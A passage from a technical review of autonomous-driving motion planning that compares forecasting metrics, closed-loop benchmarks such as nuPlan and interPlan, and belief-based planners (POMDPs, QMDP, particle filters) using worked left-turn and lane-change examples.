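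These scores leave out much of what a planner needs. An oncoming car that is 4.5 metres further along than expected may hit the ego vehicle, while one 4.5 metres further back delays it slightly at most, yet the scores treat both errors the same. The best-of-six score is also the same whether the software gave the turning path a probability of 30 per cent or 1 per cent. And an average over all the cars in a scene can improve because the forecasts got better for cars that are driving away.

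The differences between leading models are also very small. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) point out that less than 15 centimetres of error separated the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. An oncoming car at 13 metres per second covers that distance in about a hundredth of a second. They add that models in competitions make one forecast per scene, whereas a car on the road makes new forecasts continuously. A model whose forecasts keep changing can make the car start, brake and start again, but it loses no points for this in a competition.

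Negative log-likelihood scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what actually happened. The score is minus the logarithm of that probability, or probability density, so lower is better. If the driver turns, a forecast that gave turning a 30 per cent chance scores 1.2, and one that gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 4.6. Researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Calibration alone isn't enough for a planner, because software that gives every driver the same 5 per cent chance of going straight can be perfectly calibrated and still leave the car waiting.

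### Whether better forecasts give better driving

*On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit from a clearly better forecast. The researchers gave the same planner forecasts from two models with nearly identical designs, Trajectron++ and the newer HAICU. The main difference is that HAICU also uses the uncertainty in the perception software's output about whether an object is a car, a cyclist or something else.

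On recorded traffic, HAICU's best of five predictions had an average displacement error of 0.96 metres, compared with 1.11 for Trajectron++, and its negative log-likelihood was also better. But the planned paths were on average 0.449 metres from the human driver's path with HAICU and 0.454 metres with Trajectron++, and the closest distance to another vehicle was about 8.5 metres with both. In one left turn, Trajectron++ predicted with high confidence that a nearby car would go straight when it was turning, and HAICU gave some probability to both, yet the two plans were nearly the same.

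The test was very unlikely to find a large difference. It was open-loop: after each step, the researchers put the ego vehicle back where the human driver had been, so a bad decision could not lead to a worse situation. They also gave the planner the human driver's final position as its goal. They acknowledge that most of the misjudged cars posed no danger to the ego vehicle.

Largely the same group then ran a closed-loop test, in which the ego vehicle has to live with its earlier decisions. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, used simulated traffic from nuPlan that reacts to the ego vehicle. They added a simple forecaster that assumes everyone keeps the same velocity. These are the results when the planner looked eight seconds ahead:

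| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error, best of five | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Progress, as a share of the human driver's | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Overall nuPlan score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

HAICU had the largest displacement error and the best overall score. Shah and colleagues conclude that for planners that use the whole forecast, the quality of the probabilities matters more than the displacement error. The comparison between HAICU and Trajectron++ supports this, but the results for the constant-velocity forecaster do not. It had by far the worst probabilities, yet it beat Trajectron++ on every measure of driving in the table and made the most progress of all.

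HAICU and Trajectron++ had the same calibration error on nuPlan, 0.13, but HAICU's forecasts were narrower and gave more probability to what happened. HAICU is also designed to use uncertainty about object types as an input, but nuPlan does not record it, so the closed-loop result is little evidence of whether that input helps.

The researchers then multiplied the variance of HAICU's forecasts by various factors before giving them to the planner. Cutting the variance to a quarter, which halves the standard deviation, raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowered time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. In the left-turn example, halving the standard deviation would shorten the margin for a 1 in 1,000 limit from 12.4 to 6.2 metres, or by about half a second. This removes unnecessary waiting if the original forecast was too wide, but if that forecast was accurate, the car goes sooner only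 by taking more risk.

Scaling the variance to a third gave the best overall score, 0.77, compared with 0.73 without scaling. Each score has a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Widening the forecasts also lowered the time to collision, which is hard to explain as a simple trade-off between safety and progress.

### Forecasts that change the traffic

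Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* for why forecasting scores on recorded data predict driving performance so poorly. A forecast changes what the self-driving car does, and other drivers respond to that, but in a recording their behaviour is already fixed. The researchers call this difference the dynamics gap.

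They tested eight forecasters with two planners in a simulator of dense city traffic, with 50 scenarios for each forecaster in each experiment. One planner, RVO, reacts to a single expected path for each road user, while the other, DESPOT, plans under uncertainty. They scored driving by averaging speed, smoothness and safety, where safety meant how rarely the car came within a metre of anyone.

Average displacement error on recorded simulator traffic had no significant correlation with driving quality. With DESPOT, forecasters with larger errors tended to produce better driving. When the researchers measured the same error while the car was driving with each forecaster, it correlated much more strongly with driving quality. They attribute 77.0 per cent of the mismatch to the dynamics gap with RVO and 70.3 per cent with DESPOT.

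These percentages describe changes in a correlation across only eight forecasters, and they overlap with other explanations. With RVO, scoring the best of several guesses instead of one moved the correlation by 0.70, nearly as much as the 0.77 for the dynamics gap, out of a total mismatch of 1.00. The study combines speed with smoothness and safety, so it doesn't show how much time a better forecast would save.

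Computing time also mattered, because a forecaster's delay can hurt performance more than its accuracy helps. When the simulator ran in real time, DESPOT scored 0.753 with the constant-velocity forecaster, which takes a thousandth of a second, and 0.637 with LaneGCN, a neural network that uses the road map and takes 24 thousandths. When the simulator ran 30 times slower, giving the planner more time to compute, DESPOT's score with LaneGCN rose to 0.742, still below its 0.761 with constant velocity.

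Bouzidi and colleagues also found that lower forecasting error on recorded data did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, the car drove as well or better with models that had up to 86 per cent fewer parameters than the full-sized ones. Bouzidi's team considers it critical that forecasts stay consistent from one moment to the next, whereas Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving. Both results could be right for their own setting, because the teams used different planners, and traffic reacted to the car in Tran's simulator but was replayed from recordings in Bouzidi's.

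So a better score on recorded data is poor evidence that a car will drive better or wait less. Forecasting may still be important, because the experiments mostly compare models whose differences seldom affected the car's decision.

### Working out which uncertainty matters

A planner can estimate whether an answer would be useful before trying to get it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, do this with a quantity they call expected planning gain. The planner works out the cost of its best plan under its present cautious assumptions, then imagines many ways the uncertainty might be resolved and works out the best plan for each. The gain is the average of

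(cost under cautious assumptions − cost once the answer is known) / cost under cautious assumptions

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the oncoming driver is turning, and the ego vehicle will wait ten seconds unless it learns that they are. Suppose also that only time matters. If the vehicle could find out immediately and with certainty, it would save ten seconds in 30 per cent of cases, or three seconds on average. If finding out takes three seconds, the average saving falls to 2.1 seconds. If a pedestrian is blocking the exit for the whole ten seconds anyway, the saving is zero, however uncertain the driver's intention is.

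The experiments concern unfamiliar objects. In CARLA, the car could ask a large vision-language model in the cloud for help when its own software did not recognise something, such as a rubbish bin. On a 110-metre course with four such objects, the car took an average of 22.35 seconds when it used expected planning gain to decide when to ask, 24.09 seconds when it asked every five seconds, and 25.94 seconds when it never asked. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the car asked twice when using expected planning gain and four times when asking at regular intervals.

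The biggest saving came at a junction, where the selective car took 17.28 seconds and the regular one took 23.40. Both ended up behind an unfamiliar vehicle moving at 4 metres per second. The selective car sent a query about it and overtook, while the regular car followed it to the finish. Much of the difference comes from one well-timed overtake in a single scenario. On another course with no unfamiliar objects, the selective car was slightly slower, at 43.00 seconds against 42.31.

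These results support asking for information only when it could change the plan. They are weaker evidence about human drivers, because a cloud model can identify a rubbish bin immediately but cannot look up whether a driver intends to turn. Chen and colleagues leave drivers' intentions to future work.

### How simulators treat a cautious car

How other vehicles behave in a simulator can make caution look better or worse than it is. If they replay a recording, a car behind may hit an ego vehicle that waits where the human driver in the recording went ahead. nuPlan limits this problem by penalizing only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. Replayed cars also never make room, so an assertive planner looks more dangerous than it would be in real traffic.

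With reactive traffic, by contrast, pushing in looks safer than it is, because the standard simulated driver in nuPlan brakes as soon as the ego vehicle enters its lane. The simulated driver also ignores a car alongside it, even where two lanes are about to merge.

nuPlan scores a car on a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and compliance with the speed limit. The score drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or stands still for too long. A car can therefore do well by following its lane at a safe distance. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that PDM-Closed, the planner from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored 92 out of 100 although it cannot change lanes.

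They also looked at 51 nuPlan scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, the cause was a fault in the simulation or unrealistic behaviour by other vehicles. None contained a lane change that required interaction with other traffic.

Their own benchmark, interPlan, requires more active driving. Its 80 scenarios include construction zones, crashed vehicles blocking the road, pedestrians stepping out, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, and part of the score in the lane-change scenarios depends on completing the lane changes. PDM-Closed's score fell to 42, still the best among the existing planners. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds another 80 rare scenarios built with interPlan's tools.

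Even interPlan gives a lot of credit for staying in lane. PDM-Closed scored 62 in each of the three lane-change categories without ever reaching the required lane. IDM+MOBIL, a planner that can change lanes, reached the right lane in 52 per cent of cases but avoided collisions in only 80 per cent. It scored about 70 in light and heavy traffic but only 21 in medium traffic. An engineer choosing by score alone could reasonably pick the planner that never reaches the required lane over the one that sometimes crashes. That may be the right choice, but a score of 62 doesn't show that the planner failed every lane change.

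Tests with a time limit penalize cautious planners more. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving systems on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The open-loop progress score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop success, compared with 0.45 for the open-loop collision score. Systems that gave up progress for safety ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly and running out of time. With only eight systems, the difference between the two correlations is uncertain, but the penalty for slow driving is built into the closed-loop test.

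### A safer planner that made less progress

Changing how a planner scores possible paths can change how the car drives, as *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained RAPiD, a fast planner, to imitate a slower one called DiffusionPlanner. RAPiD generates 32 possible paths and picks the one that a separate neural network rates highest. The researchers trained that network with a reward that lowered the weight on progress from 5 to 2, raised the weight on comfort from 2 to 5, and penalized driving close to the vehicle ahead.

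They tested both planners in reactive traffic on three sets of nuPlan scenarios. Higher is better on every measure, and 1 is perfect.

| Scenarios | Measure | DiffusionPlanner | RAPiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | No collision | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| | Time to collision | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| | Progress | 0.937 | 0.885 |
| Test14 | No collision | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| | Time to collision | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| | Progress | 0.941 | 0.892 |
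| Test14-hard | No collision | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| | Time to collision | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| | Progress | 0.898 | 0.885 |

Safety rose and progress fell on all three sets. In the overall nuPlan score on Val14, RAPiD was slightly below DiffusionPlanner in reactive traffic (82.13 vs. 82.80) and slightly above it in replayed traffic (90.01 vs. 89.87). On interPlan, RAPiD scored 30 and DiffusionPlanner 29, both well below PDM-Closed.

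Reddy and colleagues attribute the lost progress to the new weights. That is probably part of the reason, but another of their experiments suggests that imitation also reduced progress. When RAPiD generated only one path, its progress on Val14 was 0.872 and its no-collision score 0.943, both lower than DiffusionPlanner's. Choosing among 32 paths raised progress to 0.885 and the no-collision score to 0.955, but progress remained below DiffusionPlanner's. The new reward had also slightly influenced the single-path version during training, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of imitation from those of the new weights.

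Researchers would have to compare RAPiD's and DiffusionPlanner's curves across many weights, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer did with their methods, to find out whether RAPiD is a better planner or only a more cautious one. DiffusionPlanner might have matched RAPiD's safety with less loss of progress if it had used the same selection network.

Given how the left-turn example weighs delay against a crash, preventing even one crash in 1,000 runs would be well worth giving up about 5 per cent of progress. But a no-collision score of 0.955 means that the car causes a collision in roughly one run in twenty. This rate is so far from 1 in 18 million that engineers cannot use the scores to decide how much caution the car should use on the road.

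## Estimating another driver's intentions and temperament

A driver's movements give evidence about temperament as well as intentions. For example, a driver who follows the car in front closely is probably less willing to make room. To use this evidence, the planner needs a belief and a rule for revising it as the other car moves. A belief is the planner's current set of probabilities for the things it cannot observe.

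### Updating a belief when the car slows

In the left-turn example, the forecast gives the oncoming driver a 30 per cent chance of turning and a 70 per cent chance of going straight. Over the next second, the oncoming car slows from 13 to 11 metres per second. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers who are about to turn slow down this much at this distance, but only 5 per cent of drivers who go straight do. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each intention by the share of drivers with that intention who slow down this much, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

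| | Turning | Going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of slowing this much | 60% | 5% |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.035 |
| Belief after | 84% | 16% |

If the car slows in the same way for another second, the chance of a turn rises to 98 per cent. That is still too low if the car is close and fast, because under the earlier calculation only 1 driver in 180,000 could go straight. Reaching that level would take six such observations.

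A planner that updates its belief every tenth of a second needs more than 0.6 seconds to reach that level of confidence, because its observations are not independent. A driver who is braking now will almost certainly still be braking a tenth of a second later, whatever the reason. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, compared a standard driving model with recordings of German motorway drivers. Drivers' departures from the model were still noticeable about 1.5 seconds later and took about five seconds to fade completely. A planner that treats each observation as independent evidence will therefore become far too confident in its estimate.

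Bayes' rule also divides probability only among the explanations that engineers have included. If these are only turning and going straight, the planning software will treat a driver who slows down for a dog in the road as probably turning, even though the driver may speed up again once the dog has gone.

Planners can use the same rule for other intentions. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a driver in the next lane will yield or pass when the self-driving car plans to move into that lane. They use the two cars' relative speed, distance and acceleration, and a score for how much the driver seems to put others' progress ahead of their own.

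### Modelling different kinds of driver

Temperament is harder to estimate than a choice between two routes, because the planner first needs to know what a timid or an aggressive driver would do in a given situation. Many studies use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates how a driver speeds up or slows down behind another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (g* / g)²]

g* = g₀ + T × v + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

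Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is their preferred speed, g is the gap to the car in front and g* is their preferred gap. The preferred gap depends on the distance they leave when stationary (g₀), the time gap they like to keep (T), how fast they are closing on the car in front (Δv), their maximum acceleration (a) and the braking they find comfortable (b). Drivers accelerate less as they approach their preferred speed and brake when the gap is too short.

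A second model, MOBIL, decides when a driver changes lane. The driver moves over if

own gain + p × (gain to the new follower + gain to the old follower) > threshold

Each driver's gain is the change in their acceleration, and p is the politeness of the driver considering the lane change. In the model, that driver also never changes lanes if doing so would make the driver behind them in the new lane brake too hard.

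Sunberg and Kochenderfer used these values in their study of planning around drivers' internal states. The last row applies the IDM formula to a driver 40 metres behind another car when both are travelling at 25 metres per second.

| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Preferred time gap (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap when stationary (m) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
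| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Politeness | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Threshold for changing lane (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Acceleration in the example (m/s²) | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 |

In the same situation, the timid driver brakes, the normal driver eases off and the aggressive driver speeds up. They also differ in when they change lanes. Suppose that changing lanes would let a driver accelerate by an extra 0.5 metres per second squared, but would reduce the new follower's acceleration by 0.6 and leave the old follower's unchanged. The aggressive driver ignores this reduction and changes lanes. The normal driver subtracts half of it from the gain, which leaves 0.2, and also changes lanes. The timid driver subtracts all of it and stays.

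### Particle filters

Traits such as a preferred time gap can take any value within a range, so the planner cannot list every possibility and apply Bayes' rule to each. A particle filter tests a large sample of guesses instead. Each guess, or particle, is one complete set of traits that the driver might have. At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. It uses the driving model to simulate what a driver with each set of traits would do next, with some random variation.
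2. It compares each prediction with what the real car did, and gives more weight to the particles that came closest.
3. It draws a new sample in which particles with more weight appear more often.
4. It changes some particles slightly, so that the sample does not shrink to copies of a single guess.

*Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (Kruse, Yel and colleagues, 2022) used a particle filter to estimate one trait, a driver's willingness to let a merging car in, scored from 0 to 1. In its model, the driver makes room if the merging car's time to the merge point is less than the driver's own time multiplied by the score. If the merging car is four seconds from the merge point and the other driver is five, the driver makes room only with a score above 0.8. When the particles, or candidate scores, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, seeing the driver slow down leaves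 nearly all the weight on 0.9. This observation can't distinguish a true score of 0.85 from one of 0.95, but the planner doesn't need that distinction here because both drivers would behave the same way.

Their learning planner caused no hard braking in 500 simulated merges. A planner that assumed every driver would cooperate caused hard braking in 65.2 per cent of the merges with an uncooperative driver. This is good evidence against assuming cooperation. It doesn't show that learning saves time, because a planner that assumed nobody would cooperate also caused no hard braking, and merged sooner than the learning planner when the driver was cooperative. The self-driving car started slightly ahead in these tests, so avoiding an uncooperative driver meant speeding up.

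Particle filters also work on recordings of real drivers. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung et al., 2021) fitted IDM traits to individuals in three sets of recorded traffic, and included how erratically each person drove as a separate trait. An earlier test, *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020), found that the particles settled on similar values as the filter processed more of each drive. Settling shows that the filter has found the traits that make the model fit the driver best, although even the best fit may describe the driver badly.

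*DriveMind* (2026) uses a method related to the particle filter, but replaces numerical traits with weighted descriptions of the scene in ordinary language. This lets the software evaluate explanations that no engineer listed in advance.

### Planning with a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of choices when part of the situation is hidden. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the method from operations research into artificial intelligence. For a self-driving car, its main parts are:

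- the state, which includes every car's position and speed and every driver's hidden traits
- the actions the car can take
- a model of how the state changes after each action
- the observations, which here show the other cars' movements but not the traits
- a reward for good outcomes and a penalty for bad ones.

The planner looks for a policy (a rule that gives an action for every belief it might have) that maximizes the total expected reward. The policy takes later observations into account. In the left turn, one policy might be to wait a second, go if the oncoming car has slowed to 9 metres per second, and otherwise keep waiting. A planner that does not model its later observations cannot calculate how useful it is to wait that second.

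If nothing is hidden, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is much easier to solve. Large partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) are too hard to solve exactly, so planners approximate the solutions. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, simulates many possible futures, mostly trying the actions that turned out well in earlier simulations.

### Three lane changes in a kilometre

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested whether planning with a belief makes a car both safer and quicker. Their simulated car started in the right-hand lane of a four-lane motorway and had to reach the left-hand lane within 1,000 metres. At 33 metres per second, that leaves about 30 seconds for three lane changes.

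A run succeeded if the car reached the left lane in time. It was unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 metres per second squared or drove slower than 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour. The planner received a reward for success and a penalty for unsafe events. The researchers tested each planner with five penalty weights, making 5,000 runs at each weight.

All the planners used the same kind of tree search, so the main difference between them was how they treated uncertainty about drivers.

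| Planner | Assumption about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | Everyone has the normal traits | Often succeeded, but with many unsafe runs |
| All variation is noise | Each driver's traits change at random at every step | Safe, but never succeeded in more than 80% of runs |
| Average estimate | Each driver has the average traits in the planner's belief | Usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
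| QMDP | Traits are uncertain now, but known after one step | Better than the average estimate |
| Full belief (POMCPOW) | Traits are uncertain, and later observations will reveal more | As good as QMDP or better |

The first planner is overconfident because it treats a plan as safe even when the plan is safe only if the other driver behaves normally. In the IDM example, it assumes the driver behind a gap will slow down, but an aggressive driver would speed up and close the gap.

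The second planner accounts for aggressive drivers but can't infer which drivers are aggressive. Suppose one driver in ten would close a gap. If temperament is fixed, the chance that a particular driver will do so is 10 per cent, and it falls as the driver leaves the gap open. If temperament is redrawn independently at every step, the chance that the driver closes the gap at some point in ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Even after the driver has left the gap open for ten steps, the chance for the next ten is still 65 per cent, so the planner keeps rejecting gaps that a timid driver would have left open.

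The average estimate fails differently, because it can describe a kind of driver that the planner has ruled out. If the planner assigns equal probability to a driver being timid or aggressive, and none to anything in between, the average is a normal driver.

Compared with the first two planners, the full-belief planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50 per cent (a rise from 60 to 90 per cent would be an increase of that size). An operator could not expect to get both gains in full, because they are two ways of using the same improvement. Adjusting the weight on safety in the first two planners could not provide this improvement, because the full-belief planner's curve was better than theirs.

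In the same experiment, one increase in the penalty for danger made unsafe runs more common for two of the planners with poor driver models. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest this was probably because the car took longer to cross the motorway, which gave more time for something to go wrong. Hard braking per kilometre fell, but the car drove more kilometres. The result supports the earlier warning that extra caution can add risk, at least in simulation and for planners that predict people badly.

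### When one trait reveals the others

The benefit of the full-belief planner depended on how strongly drivers' traits were correlated. The researchers simulated three populations with the same range for each trait. In the first, the traits were independent, so a fast driver was as likely as a slow one to be polite. In the second, a driver's level of aggressiveness determined every trait. The third was in between, with a correlation of 0.75.

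If a single level of aggressiveness determines all of a driver's traits, the planner can infer them all from whichever is easiest to observe. A car travelling freely at 38 metres per second must have an aggressive driver, so the planner can infer that the driver is also impolite and keeps a short gap. This leaves little uncertainty to plan around, and even the average-estimate planner did nearly as well as a planner given every driver's true traits.

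When the traits were independent, a driver's speed did not help predict whether they would make room. In this case, QMDP did much better than the average estimate, and the full-belief planner did much better than QMDP. All of them still did much worse than the all-knowing planner, because a driver may not reveal some traits until the car is already moving over.

An engineer choosing between a simple planner and a complex one therefore needs to know how strongly real drivers' traits are correlated. Fits of IDM to recorded motorway traffic suggest mostly weak correlations, the strongest about 0.25. Real drivers would then be closer to the population with independent traits, for which the complex planner is worth the extra computation. However, errors in fitting the traits can make correlations look weaker than they are, and these fits do not include politeness.

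### If the driver model is wrong

Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave the planner the true distribution of drivers' traits in the main experiment, then gave it false information in later tests. Assuming the wrong correlation between traits did little harm, although planning for correlated traits helped when the traits were fully correlated.

Assuming too narrow a range reduced the planner's performance more than assuming too wide a range. The planner always assumed time gaps between one and two seconds, for example, while the researchers widened the true range to between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. Performance then dropped substantially, both in absolute terms and compared with the all-knowing planner. When the true range was narrower than the planner assumed, performance dropped very little.

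They conclude that engineers should assume a wide range of drivers. This slows the car less than it would in worst-case planning, because a planner that learns can start with a wide range and narrow it for each driver it observes. Narrowing the range takes enough observation, so the estimate for a driver who has just come into view is still uncertain.

These tests changed the drivers' traits, but the simulated drivers still followed IDM and MOBIL, the same models the planner used to predict them. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver models the main weakness of their study, because IDM and MOBIL were designed to reproduce traffic flow, not the behaviour of individuals. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) fitted IDM and another simple model to three recorded drives, with errors between 11 and 30 per cent. Part of the error arose because people vary their driving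 style over time, whereas each simulated driver's traits stayed the same.

Traits that are easy to learn in simulation can also be hard to estimate from real driving. Zhang and Sun used four versions of their method to estimate one motorway driver's preferred speed, and got 15.6, 15.7, 18.9 and 29.6 metres per second. The driver was in stop-and-go traffic and never had a chance to go faster. In such cases the estimate depends mostly on what the researchers assumed beforehand.

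The safety results are also limited because crashes were impossible in the simulations. The simulated drivers always stopped in time, and the researchers removed any action by the self-driving car that would have led to a collision. They argue that a real car would have a separate system for preventing crashes, and that nobody had a suitable model of how people drive just before a crash. Both reasons are sensible, but halving the rate of hard braking and very slow driving does not necessarily halve the rate of crashes.

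The study also did not measure how many seconds the car saved, so a car that reached the left lane after 400 metres counted the same as one that took 990. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017), a preliminary version of the study, used the average time to reach the lane. In that version, planners that learned drivers' traits also came close to the all-knowing planner, especially when hidden traits were correlated with visible ones.

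### What QMDP gives up

QMDP is attractive because it needs much less computation than planning with the full belief. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it. For each possible state, the planner works out how good an action would be if it knew that state for certain, then averages the results using its belief:

value of action = sum of (probability of state × value of action in that state)

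QMDP's estimate is correct only if all uncertainty disappears after the next step. Suppose the ego vehicle has ruled out turning immediately, and the oncoming car will be out of the way in five seconds whatever its driver does. If the planner learns after one second that the driver is turning, the ego vehicle can go then. With a 0.3 probability that the driver is turning, QMDP therefore gives an average delay from waiting of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 seconds.

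Now suppose that standing still will reveal nothing, while edging forward for a second will let the cameras see the other car's front wheels but cause discomfort equivalent to a 0.2-second delay. Including that discomfort, the average delay is 4 seconds for edging forward and 5 for standing still. QMDP assumes that the answer will become known either way, so it estimates 4 seconds for edging forward and 3.8 for standing still, and chooses to stand still. A planner that used the full belief would edge forward.

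Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning* that QMDP cannot plan actions to gain information but can still work surprisingly well. It does well when the car learns what it needs without trying to, as in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's motorway example, where other drivers' ordinary driving revealed their traits. Other planners, such as the one in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), choose some movements partly for what they will reveal about a driver.

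### Planning in milliseconds

Planning with beliefs used to take too long for a car that replans every tenth of a second. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to 14 milliseconds by using QMDP's assumption that uncertainty vanishes after the first action. Under that assumption, each possible future is a separate problem, so a processor can work on many at once. The planner samples 64 futures and looks eight seconds ahead. It chooses among nine manoeuvres, each combining one of three routes with a small shift left, a small shift right or no shift.

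They compared it on nuPlan with two other POMDP planners, Hi-Drive and HyP-DESPOT, and with PDM-Hybrid, which combines fixed rules with a learned component. These are the scores out of 100 in reactive traffic.

| Planner | Planning time | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 171 ms | 92.14 | 76.12 |
| Hi-Drive | 503 ms | 93.01 | 83.07 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 259 ms | 93.07 | 82.83 |
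| Vec-QMDP, shorter limit | 9 ms | 93.15 | 84.23 |
| Vec-QMDP, longer limit | 14 ms | 93.22 | 84.23 |

An oncoming car travelling at 13 metres per second moves 6.5 metres while Hi-Drive plans and less than 20 centimetres while Vec-QMDP plans. These distances are based on planning times on a server processor, excluding forecasting. With forecasting, Vec-QMDP took 65 milliseconds, which is still within a tenth of a second. Jin and colleagues expect planning alone to take about 2.2 times as long on a processor built for cars, or roughly 31 milliseconds.

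Vec-QMDP plans 36 times faster than Hi-Drive, but this raised the driving score by only 0.2 points in ordinary scenes and 1.2 in hard ones. Allowing more than 14 milliseconds for planning brought almost no further improvement. Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid this kind of planning, but more computing time won't make up for what the model leaves out. In Vec-QMDP's simulated futures, the other cars follow fixed paths whatever the self-driving car does, so the planner cannot account for a driver who would make room. It also bases its uncertainty on a general forecast of possible paths and does not estimate each driver's temperament.

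*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) saves time by searching less. It uses a neural network to estimate how promising a situation is, along with a confidence in that estimate. When the confidence is high, the planner stops searching further ahead. The confidence had to be corrected, because the version without this correction was the least safe, although it was the fastest to compute.

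HyPlan was tested in simulated scenes that accident researchers had identified as especially dangerous. In the table, NavPPO is a neural network that acts without planning ahead, IS-DESPOTp is a POMDP planner without a neural network, and LEADER combines a neural network with a POMDP planner.

| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to reach the goal | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
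| NavPPO | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 seconds | 33 ms |
| IS-DESPOTp | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 seconds | 251 ms |
| LEADER | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 seconds | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 seconds | 161 ms |

HyPlan had the fewest crashes and near misses but was the slowest to arrive. It had about two fewer crashes per 100 runs than NavPPO and took 57 per cent longer. Its computation takes 161 milliseconds, including 150 for planning, so it would miss a 100-millisecond deadline.

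The hidden intentions in these scenes were those of pedestrians crossing the road, whom the planner modeled as walking in a straight line to their goal. The results show that a learned network can shorten a POMDP search, but they provide little evidence about estimating the temperament of human drivers. Using a POMDP also does not guarantee better driving, since IS-DESPOTp crashed more often than NavPPO and took longer to arrive.

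## Plans that wait to commit until the other driver's intention is clear

At the left turn, a contingency plan starts with one segment that is safe whether the oncoming driver turns or goes straight, followed by a separate continuation for each case. This helps because the ego vehicle can often find out what the driver will do before it has to enter the oncoming lane. A single path that is safe in both cases has to stay out of that lane until the other car has passed, even if its driver will probably turn.

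A single-path planner that replans ten times a second can also go once the driver's intention is clear. But until then it doesn't count being in a good position to go as a benefit, so it has no reason to creep forward. The planner of Pek and colleagues moves forward while keeping an emergency manoeuvre available, but it only checks that such a manoeuvre exists. A contingency planner chooses the first segment and all the continuations together, so it can give up a little speed now for a gentler stop or a quicker turn later.

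### The optimisation

Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, choose the plan that minimizes

J_shared + Σ pᵢ × Jᵢ

Here J_shared is the cost of the first segment, pᵢ is the probability of behaviour i, and Jᵢ is the cost of the continuation for that behaviour. The costs cover things like lost speed and harsh acceleration. The plan also has to meet these conditions:

- The first segment is safe against every behaviour in the forecast.
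- Each continuation is safe against its own behaviour.
- Every continuation starts from the position and speed at which the first segment ends.
- The car can physically drive all of it.

An unlikely behaviour has little weight in the planner's objective, but the plan still needs a safe continuation for it. Mustafa and colleagues count a path as safe if the probability of a collision, multiplied by its severity, stays below a limit at every moment. The probabilities of the behaviours also affect the first segment of the plan. Their planner speeds up if a car in the next lane will probably stay there, and slows down and steers slightly away if that car will probably move over.

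### A second of creeping

In the left turn, suppose the oncoming driver now has a 70 per cent chance of turning, perhaps because the indicator is flashing. The ego vehicle creeps forward for one second, and by then the driver's intention is clear. If the driver is turning, the ego vehicle goes, having lost at most a second. If not, it stops short of the oncoming lane and waits for the road to clear, with a total delay of 8 seconds. The expected delay is

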